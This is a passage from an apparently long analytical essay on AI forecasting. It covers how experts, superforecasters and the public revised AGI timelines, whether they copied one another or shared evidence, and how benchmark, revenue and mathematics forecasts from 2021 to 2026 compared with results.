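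The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed (+0.07). About 74% of the 264 ended within one point of their first answer, while 15% (roughly 40 people) rose by more than a point and 11% (roughly 29) fell by more than a point. If those 69 people had been equally likely to move up or down, a split at least this favourable to "up" would happen by chance about one time in nine.

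The institute matched the same people across the two surveys, so a change in who answered can't explain the result, though it can on Metaculus. But the two sets of figures measure different things. A panelist could move their AGI forecast from 2035 to 2030 and still call AI the technology of the century in 2040. The surveys also fell on either side of the pessimism of late 2025, so someone who lengthened their timeline in the autumn and shortened it again in the spring would seem not to have changed it.

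Superforecasters closed about half of the gap to the experts. The averages don't show whether they moved because they read the experts' first answers, which the organisers had published, or because they had started too low and learned from the same news.

### Copying or shared evidence

When many forecasts move in the same direction, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If ten people revised their forecasts independently, and each was equally likely to move earlier or later, all ten would move the same way only one time in 512. But a single striking model release could move all ten without any copying. Three kinds of evidence can help distinguish copying from a shared reaction to news: when people revise, whether earlier revisions predict later ones, and whether people with private information move first.

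People who respond to evidence should revise their forecasts soon after a model release or a new measurement, whether or not they know each other, while people who copy should revise after someone they trust does. In August 2025, new evidence and a trusted person's revision arrived together. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen a case for very fast progress that year, perhaps reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. OpenAI's GPT-5 and METR's data showed progress somewhat faster than the historical rate, but no great jump. Kokotajlo then gave his new median of late 2029, recommended Greenblatt's analysis and mentioned that they had had a good conversation the day before. He had seen GPT-5 too, so no one can tell how much of his change was due to the model and how much to the conversation.

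A year later, Kokotajlo adjusted one input to his forecast partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when the automated coder will arrive from how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo thought that AI was doubling programmers' speed and that a twentyfold speed-up would be enough for an automated coder. The part of the speed-up above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling about every 3.6 months, but Kokotajlo used five months.

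The automated coder is about 15 months away at 3.6 months per doubling, and about 21 months away at five. So Kokotajlo's respect for two colleagues accounted for up to half a year of the forecast. Greenblatt also influenced it a second way, because Kokotajlo used Greenblatt's private estimate of the current speed-up. A reader who treated the broad agreement among Greenblatt, Lifland and Kokotajlo as three separate opinions would have counted some of them more than once.

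Kokotajlo was open about all this, which is rare and useful. He was less careful when he became somewhat more confident because three extrapolations, based on programming speed, revenue and time horizons, gave nearly the same date. The same person had chosen the inputs for all three, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors admitted they might unconsciously have favoured inputs that confirmed their views.

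The reaction to METR's report in November 2026 is the clearest case of one source moving many people's forecasts. Mowshowitz collected the revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, on his blog thezvi, and the AI Futures team named the report as the biggest single influence on theirs. By the usual standard this was new evidence, and they were all responding to METR rather than copying one another. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic had redacted the most important data. Outsiders could not fully check the reasoning, so accepting the conclusion meant deferring to the four people who had seen everything.

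Deferring to METR may well have been sensible, since it takes no money from AI companies and its researchers had access that nobody else had. But METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of those companies, and one co-author of the report turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Mother Jones calls the community around these forecasts a small world, and mentions that Cotra, who now works at METR, is married to Christiano. Both were at the top of Clarke's 2022 survey, and both were among the most quoted people in November 2026.

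Later that month OpenAI published fuller data on its own research and found, on a measure similar to METR's, only a small increase in its rate of progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the most influential forecasts rely on METR's benchmark data, while figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work. OpenAI's report can be used to test whether people follow the evidence regardless of its source. Those who do should have moved at least slightly back towards later dates after it was published, unless they had reason to think Anthropic was further ahead.

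If a forecaster has already taken all her evidence into account, her last revision shouldn't indicate the direction of her next one. FutureSearch's author admitted he felt he knew which way he would move next, and rightly took this as a reason to move at once. Mowshowitz complained that many of the November revisions were changes people should have made months before.

Kokotajlo's record alone proves little about a trend. The table above shows three moves to later dates followed by three to earlier ones, counting a small one in August 2026, but six coin tosses produce no more than one change of direction about one time in five. Medians also drift later without any new evidence. Someone who gives AGI a steady 10% chance each year will always have a median between six and seven years away, so the median date moves a year later every year that AGI fails to arrive. Kokotajlo's median moved about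 two years later between April and November 2025, which is more than the passage of time alone would explain. A proper test would follow the probability that each person gives to AGI by one fixed date, but few of the 15 have published that often enough.

A telling sign that forecasters copy one another would be that one person's revision predicts another's, even after accounting for the news both had seen. Even a clear pattern of slow revision would not prove copying, because a person working alone can be slow to change her mind, and a group's average can lag behind the evidence even if nobody copies.

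Employees of AI companies see models months before the public does, so if timelines move because of real information, insiders should move first and outsiders should follow as it reaches them. That is broadly what happened in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing an acceleration before METR confirmed it, and that Anthropic had estimated its own speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year.

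Greenblatt, who had no inside access, had expected AI progress to be a little slower in 2026 than in 2025. He changed his mind because of what he saw AI do on large programming tasks, as he explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

Company leaders nearly always predict early dates, so they would be the first to forecast rapid progress even if they knew no more than outsiders, which makes it hard to give insiders credit for being first. Anthropic had officially predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027, and Greenblatt gave that about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, for comments or discussion, so people in this small circle can talk to one another and still disagree with a company that many of them know well. Todd (2026),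 *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, which suggests that outsiders discounted their forecasts too heavily. But Amodei moved to a later date in 2025, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Wildeford did, and it is unclear whether he moved before or after them.

The dates of these shifts are consistent with forecasters reacting to the same few releases and measurements, and with some openly deferring to others. A pure cascade would not explain why forecasters kept publishing new analyses and reversed direction when the news changed. How much of each shift came from deference is unknown, except in the rare case where a forecaster recorded it.

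### One adviser for everybody

AI models could make forecasters' errors more alike even if the forecasters never spoke to each other. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of forecasters.

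Part of this correlation is unavoidable. Two people who both forecast a 50% chance of heads on a hundred coin tosses will make identical errors, with a correlation of 1, even though neither is biased or copied the other. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those come from other research, and a fair comparison would need individual people's answers to the same 568 questions. However, all three models also leaned towards "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, and the Metaculus community had a better Brier score than the best model (0.084 against 0.161), so many of the models' shared errors were avoidable.

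Spiro then looked for signs that the models had influenced people. He took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out and compared the community's forecast just before November 2022 with its forecast in early February 2023 or soon after. Forecasts tended to move towards what the models would have said (a correlation of 0.20). But the right answer often lay in the same direction, and forecasts moved towards that too. After Spiro allowed for this, the remaining association was 0.023 (p = 0.36). Where a model's forecast was 30 points above the community's, the community moved less than one extra point towards it, or about two points at the top of the confidence interval.

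If the true pull was that small, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but based on his own standard error, an 80% chance would require roughly 1,300. The timing is a bigger limitation. In early 2023 few forecasters had made ChatGPT part of their work, and the models Spiro queried did not exist yet, so the result provides almost no evidence about how forecasters behave in 2026.

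Forecasters now have much better reasons to listen to AI. Spiro thought Metaculus users were unlikely to copy AI because the users were much more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on standard questions, and general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems. Someone who ignores them when predicting next month's election is probably making a mistake. But if everyone follows the same good advice, they will all be wrong on the same questions, and the average of a thousand forecasts may be little better than the forecast of the model they all consulted.

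The case for listening to AI models is weaker for AGI dates, since a track record on questions that resolve within months may not carry over to questions that resolve in decades. Their advice is also less independent than it seems, because their training data probably include *Biological Anchors*, *AI 2027*, the Metaculus medians and years of argument about all three. A forecaster who asks a model for a second opinion may get back a blend of opinions she has already read. Spiro found a hint of this even before ChatGPT. Across five subject areas, people and models had overestimated the chance of "yes" in much the same areas (a correlation of 0.87, p = 0.053). He proposes giving a random subset of forecasters access to AI and withholding it from the rest, which would measure the influence directly. The organisers would have to compare the spread of errors within each group, as well as its average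 accuracy, to show whether AI makes people's errors more alike.

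## Forecasts that were too slow, from 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, most of the large errors in scored forecasts of AI progress have been underestimates. The record begins with a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, opened in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Contestants predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025, for prizes of $5,000 per question. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests that Steinhardt's group had built. The best AI system scored 6.9% on MATH at the time, and at least one person had told the group that the benchmark was pointless because AI was so far from solving it.

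In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first round of forecasts with the results. The contestants predicted that the best score on MATH in June 2022 would be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level, they predicted 57.1%, and the best score was 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. The forecasts were closer on the other two benchmarks, where AI did somewhat better than predicted at understanding video and somewhat worse at recognising images altered to fool it.

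The MATH miss was so large partly because the 50.3% result happened to come out on the day the question closed. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly optimistic. But the contestants' longer-range forecast was also too slow. They had predicted a little over 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, and AI reached about that level three years early.

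These may have been poor forecasts, partly because Hypermind limited how wide a distribution contestants could enter. Eli Lifland, who published his own forecasts, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit explained his miss on MMLU, but he was about 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without it. Steinhardt had also paid the Samotsvety group about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score using software that had no such limit. The score that AI reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

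Some forecasters learned from this quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own predictions for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported the results. The MATH record had risen to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU record was at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus community did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's contestants missed badly on MMLU for a second time, although they had an extra month of information and Steinhardt had publicly called their median too low. One participant thought that Hypermind's users were less informed, and that showing them the current score had probably anchored their forecasts to it.

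Steinhardt also changed his mind about experts. In 2022 he guessed, mainly from what colleagues said in hallway conversations, that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the contestants. A year later, experts who had made numerical forecasts, with a small reward for accuracy, seemed to have forecast better than the superforecasters. Experts who volunteer forecasts may be unusually good at forecasting, but Steinhardt thinks the effort of making a formal prediction also helped.

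### The XPT's questions come due

The XPT's organisers asked about the same two benchmarks, for 2024 and 2030. In the first stage, which was private, superforecasters put their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%, although AI reached 50.3% around the time they were answering. Steinhardt thinks they missed that result, possibly because some ran out of time. Their final forecasts were higher, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again. In this case, reading about other forecasters' mistakes moved a forecast in the right direction.

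It did not push them far enough. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute worked out how likely each group had thought the actual results were:

- MATH: 9.3% for superforecasters and 21.4% for experts.
- MMLU: 7.2% and 25%.
- QuALITY, a test of reading long texts: 20.1% and 43.5%.
- A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when AI achieved it: 2.3% and 8.6%.

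The averages are 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. If the four results were independent, the chance of all of them would be the product of the four probabilities, about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. They were not independent, since one better model can raise every score. If all four depended on the same breakthrough, the chance could be as high as the smallest of the four figures, 2.3% for superforecasters or 8.6% for experts. The experts did better, since their figures imply a probability about 4 to 65 times higher, but they also thought the combined outcome unlikely.

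This advantage disappears across all the resolved questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. (On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress.) Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and another extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Extending the trend would not necessarily have predicted scores on the MATH benchmark, which had been stuck near 7% for a year.

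Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average forecaster to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend. On the AI benchmarks, most people erred in the same direction, so the median was wrong too.

### A group that was about right on benchmarks

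Progress on FrontierMath, a collection of hard unpublished mathematics problems, also surprised forecasters at the end of 2024. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that, in an online survey, people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was lower than the 24% o3 scored before 2025 began. Those who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts.

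By the end of 2025, the survey's median forecast had proved mostly accurate on five benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. AI Futures Project came to a similar conclusion, although respondents had underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional who expects high-level machine intelligence by 2040 and worries about the consequences, though half of the respondents expected it by 2030. So people who already believed in fast progress predicted one year of benchmark scores quite well, at least after they had seen o3.

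### LEAP's forecasts against results in 2026

LEAP's much broader panel did worse on FrontierMath, although its first survey took place half a year after o3. Murphy and colleagues report that in summer 2025 the median expert expected AI to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. According to Todd, who was on the panel, the record was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. LEAP's question is about the highest score any model reaches, which can't fall, so the median expert's forecast for 2030 was already too low more than four years before the deadline.

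Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel but still forecast only 32% for the end of 2026. He blames two mistakes. He set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend in AI progress and the faster one that began in 2024. He also didn't appreciate that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Panelists made a similar error on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Todd reports a record of 53% at the end of 2025, probably on a different set of problems, since the benchmark's makers keep replacing the problems.

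A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained just 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The median expert's forecast of 14% was about two problems. Scores on such a small test are noisy. A model that solves a third of such problems on average would get three or fewer right about one time in five, and seven or more about as often. The record is also the best of many models' attempts, so luck tends to raise it. Forecasters could have allowed for this, but a jump from one problem to five is weaker evidence of a leap in ability than the percentages suggest.

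In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would achieve by the end of the year, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR's May 8 result was 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two, with seven months of the year left. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

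Revenue forecasts are a useful check because a company can't inflate its sales by training a model on the test questions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd puts the figure at $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which most readers considered extreme, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's actual rate that month was about $65 billion. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies together may turn out too high.

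Todd also says that forecasters underestimated AI's use at work. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But the organisers had shown panelists a starting value of 2% from an early version of a study, and Murphy and colleagues note that a later version implies about 4.1%. Panelists who forecast 4% therefore expected use to double, while it rose by about 40% from the corrected starting value. They may have overestimated the growth even though their final number was too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

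### Cotra's forecast for 2026

When Ajeya Cotra made her predictions for 2026, she knew that she had underestimated algorithmic progress in 2020. On January 14, 2026, the longest 50% time horizon that METR had measured was about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

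Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called this forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That was half of her median, but one more doubling in ten months would reach it, and the last doubling had taken less than three months. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

The measurement is weak evidence. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was compatible with almost no progress since January and with a horizon already far above Cotra's 80th-percentile forecast. METR had few tasks long enough to test the model, and for many of those it had estimated the human completion time instead of measuring it. Cotra relied more on specific results. The model solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and agents elsewhere had written a web browser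 and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

LEAP's experts made their time-horizon forecast after Cotra had published her correction. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year is about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months, which is very close to the pace of 2019 to 2025. The median expert had in effect extended the long-run trend. Individuals in the XPT couldn't beat simple trend extrapolation, but here it was too slow because forecasters could choose between trends and the recent one was steeper.

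In January, Cotra had also listed five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about 20%. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scores as of August 13, which she worked out with help from two AI models. Of the easier tasks, AI had solved the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad, had played a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and could probably make a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party, and it had not quite managed a coherent four-minute film. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably managed one, producing mathematics good enough for a top journal, though probably not a publishable write-up, and it was nowhere near organising a wedding.

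Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the task count is less dramatic. Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By mid-August, it had completed roughly three easier tasks and one harder one. She also warned that she had chosen easily specified tasks, which tend to suit AI.

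### Mathematics

Forecasters underestimated AI most severely in research mathematics. AI Impacts ran a new edition of its large researcher survey in December 2024 and reported it in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd gives about 2054 as the median date by which respondents expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem "like a Millennium problem". In August 2026, AI still appeared no closer than humans to solving the six open Millennium Prize Problems, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, though one OpenAI researcher thought more computing power might change that.

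On September 8 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. Todd notes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The milestone arrived about 28 years before the researchers' median date. The word "like" in the survey question leaves some doubt about what would have counted. If any famous open problem counts, AI reached the milestone somewhat earlier in 2026, and the forecast was off by slightly more. Even if only the seven prize problems count, AI reached it less than two years after the survey.

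Respondents whose median was 2054 could still have thought an early solution possible. One who believed that AI had the same small chance of succeeding each year would have put the chance of a solution by September 2026 at about 4%. Events with a 4% chance should happen now and then, but this one belongs to a long series of results that forecasters thought unlikely.

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked a better-defined question: how likely was AI to solve one of the Millennium problems, or "substantially assist" people in doing so, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040? The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave 10%, 20% and 60%. Superforecasters, the public and every category of expert gave similar answers. Todd gave 7% for 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

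Many panelists with low forecasts pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert's first two forecasts are almost identical to these figures, which assume that AI would solve the problems no faster than mathematicians had. The historical rate contained no information about AI, though such rates are usually a sensible starting point.

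A panelist who gave a very low probability for 2027 may still score well. LEAP will resolve the question as "No" unless the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, reports a solution. The institute requires at least two years between a solution's publication and a prize, and the only prize so far came more than seven years after publication. Several panelists thought this made the earlier dates almost impossible however good AI became, so their low probabilities reflected the institute's timing as much as their expectations of AI.

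The phrase "substantially assist" could also cause trouble, because a majority of five expert mathematicians must agree that the AI's part was original and probably impossible without AI. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been using AI to work on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He accused OpenAI of copying their approach to Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI denied that it had access to their work.

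Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast in June 2026 was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, so it is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed.

Mathematicians seem to have been as surprised as anyone. After OpenAI released solutions to a large number of open problems on October 6, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses. Tim Santens had thought of one of the results, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis (another Millennium problem, about prime numbers), as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a technique from his own papers in the solutions to two unrelated problems. People with nothing striking to say probably didn't write in, and none of the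 respondents had registered a forecast beforehand. But their reactions fit LEAP's finding that expertise made little difference on this question.

Hardly anyone had publicly predicted such rapid progress. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who did, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Comparing the groups

The table compares the main forecasts. Percentages are scores unless the question is about a probability, and a dash means the text above has no comparable figure.

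| Question and date of forecast | Public | Superforecasters and professional forecasters | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score in June 2022 (2021) | – | 12.7% | – | 50.3% |
| MMLU score in June 2022 (2021) | – | 57.1% | – | 68% |
| Average chance of the results on four AI benchmarks (2022) | – | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four happened |
| Chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 (2022) | – | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
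| FrontierMath score by 2030 (mid-2025) | 50% | – | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI helps solve a Millennium problem by end of 2027, chance (mid-2025) | About 10% | About 10% | 10% | OpenAI announced a Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026; not yet settled by Clay |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 (late 2025) | – | – | 14% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon by end of 2026 (spring 2026) | 3 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
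| OpenAI and Anthropic annualised revenue, end of 2026 | – | $90 billion | – | $100 billion by July |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. This holds for superforecasters in the XPT, where experts on average gave the AI results two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. By 2026 the difference had mostly disappeared. Superforecasters were slightly ahead of the experts on the 80% time horizon. They expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public's median was 2037. Superforecasters may have learned from their earlier misses, or they may be better at questions with a well-documented trend.

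The choice of benchmarks exaggerates the pattern of forecasts being too slow. Researchers build new benchmarks out of tasks that current AI fails, so scores start near zero and have little room to fall short of forecasts. Steinhardt's contest included one test on which AI progressed more slowly than predicted, but hardly anyone mentions it now.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines introduces a subtler bias. If a panelist predicts that AI will score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, a higher score in 2026 would show that she was too pessimistic, but nobody can show that she was too optimistic until the end of 2030. The same applies to the Olympiad gold medal, the survey's date of 2054 and Cotra's ten tasks. A tally made in late 2026 will therefore contain too many underestimates, even if forecasters err equally often in both directions.

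Forecasts for a fixed date that has passed avoid this problem. In these, Hypermind's contestants underestimated scores on MATH for 2022 and on MMLU for 2022 and 2023, and the XPT's participants underestimated scores on both benchmarks for 2024. The online survey's respondents were about right on benchmarks for 2025 but underestimated revenue. These results still lean clearly towards underestimation, but they cover only four years, and a single advance in language models could raise several of the scores at once.

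## Forecasts that were too fast

For most of the history of AI, forecasters instead expected progress to come faster than it did. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More than forty years after that deadline, machines still can't do all of it.

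Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for a review in 2012. The most common answer was that it was 15 to 25 years away. Experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, and much like the dates that had already failed. That is a poor record, but until human-level AI exists, forecasts can be proven too early and not too late. Someone who gave the usual answer in 2012 was predicting 2027 to 2037, and nobody knows yet whether that was too fast.

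In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small service in Austin, Texas, in 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but people still drive nearly all the cars on the road.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton has since said that he meant only reading images and was wrong about the timing. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses, so a program that reads some scans as well as they do doesn't replace them.

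### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

People remember these forecasts because they failed, so they are weak evidence of how often forecasters are too optimistic. Questions written in advance are a better test. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament of 111 questions about AI on Metaculus, with cash prizes. By June 2023, 69 of them had a clear answer. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each answer fell in the community's forecast distribution and found no sign of bias across all the questions.

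That was because two opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that error was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Prieto doubts that all of these questions were about AI progress. One set was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others were about the number of papers posted in a given six months, which may depend on when conferences set their deadlines. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after ChatGPT came out.

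When forecasts were too optimistic, they usually missed badly. Results fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, although in well-calibrated forecasts they would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often. Forecasts were no better on questions with more forecasters, at least between 25 and 100 people, roughly as one would expect if the forecasters' errors were correlated. At a correlation of 0.2, going from 25 people to 100 adds the equivalent of only half an independent forecaster.

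### Forecasts for 2025

The online survey for 2025 allows a similar comparison over a single year. Epoch AI compares the median forecasts of its 421 respondents with the results:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
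| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call advancing technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

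SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which respondents clearly overestimated progress. They expected a rise of 16 points from o3's score, but the actual rise was nine. They expected rapid progress because AI companies compete on this test and train their models to do well on it, and because scores on most benchmarks rise quickly once they leave the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI accepts these arguments and thinks the error may have been due to chance. The models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, though no single model had solved that many.

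Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

The respondents who expected public concern to rise most, to 5% or more, had often reasoned that AI would soon take many jobs or frighten people. Neither had happened on the scale they imagined.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* included many numerical predictions so that people could check the scenario later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated how fast reality was moving compared with each prediction, with 1 meaning on schedule. For example, the scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

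They concluded in February 2026 that the quantitative measures were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July, with more data, they revised the 65% to about 75%. The scenario's main story ends at the close of 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, the same events would take 49 months and finish in mid-2029, and at 75% they would finish in late 2028. Kokotajlo's median when the scenario came out was 2028, so the revised pace implies a date close to the one he expected.

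These percentages depend on the averaging method. The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75% in the February data, with a median of 84%. The time horizon has two possible values, one on schedule (1.04) and one well behind (0.66), because the published curve contained an error and didn't match the authors' own model.

Revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified fell far behind, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had it rising from 72% to 85%. The survey's respondents also overshot on this benchmark, but the two errors aren't independent, because AI Futures Project helped write the review of that survey and its members move in the same circles as many respondents. The speed-up of research from AI was also behind the scenario, mostly because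 the authors had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up.

The AI Futures Project had already moved its forecast for the full automation of coding three to five years later than in the model behind *AI 2027*. It made the change in *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new version of its forecasting model released in December. Much of the change came from the group expecting less help from AI before that point.

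Eleven months later, METR published its report on Anthropic, which made that correction look like a mistake. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR's researchers, quoted on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. *AI 2027* was too fast on valuations and on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, but it may have been too slow on the acceleration of research by late 2026.

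### What company leaders predicted

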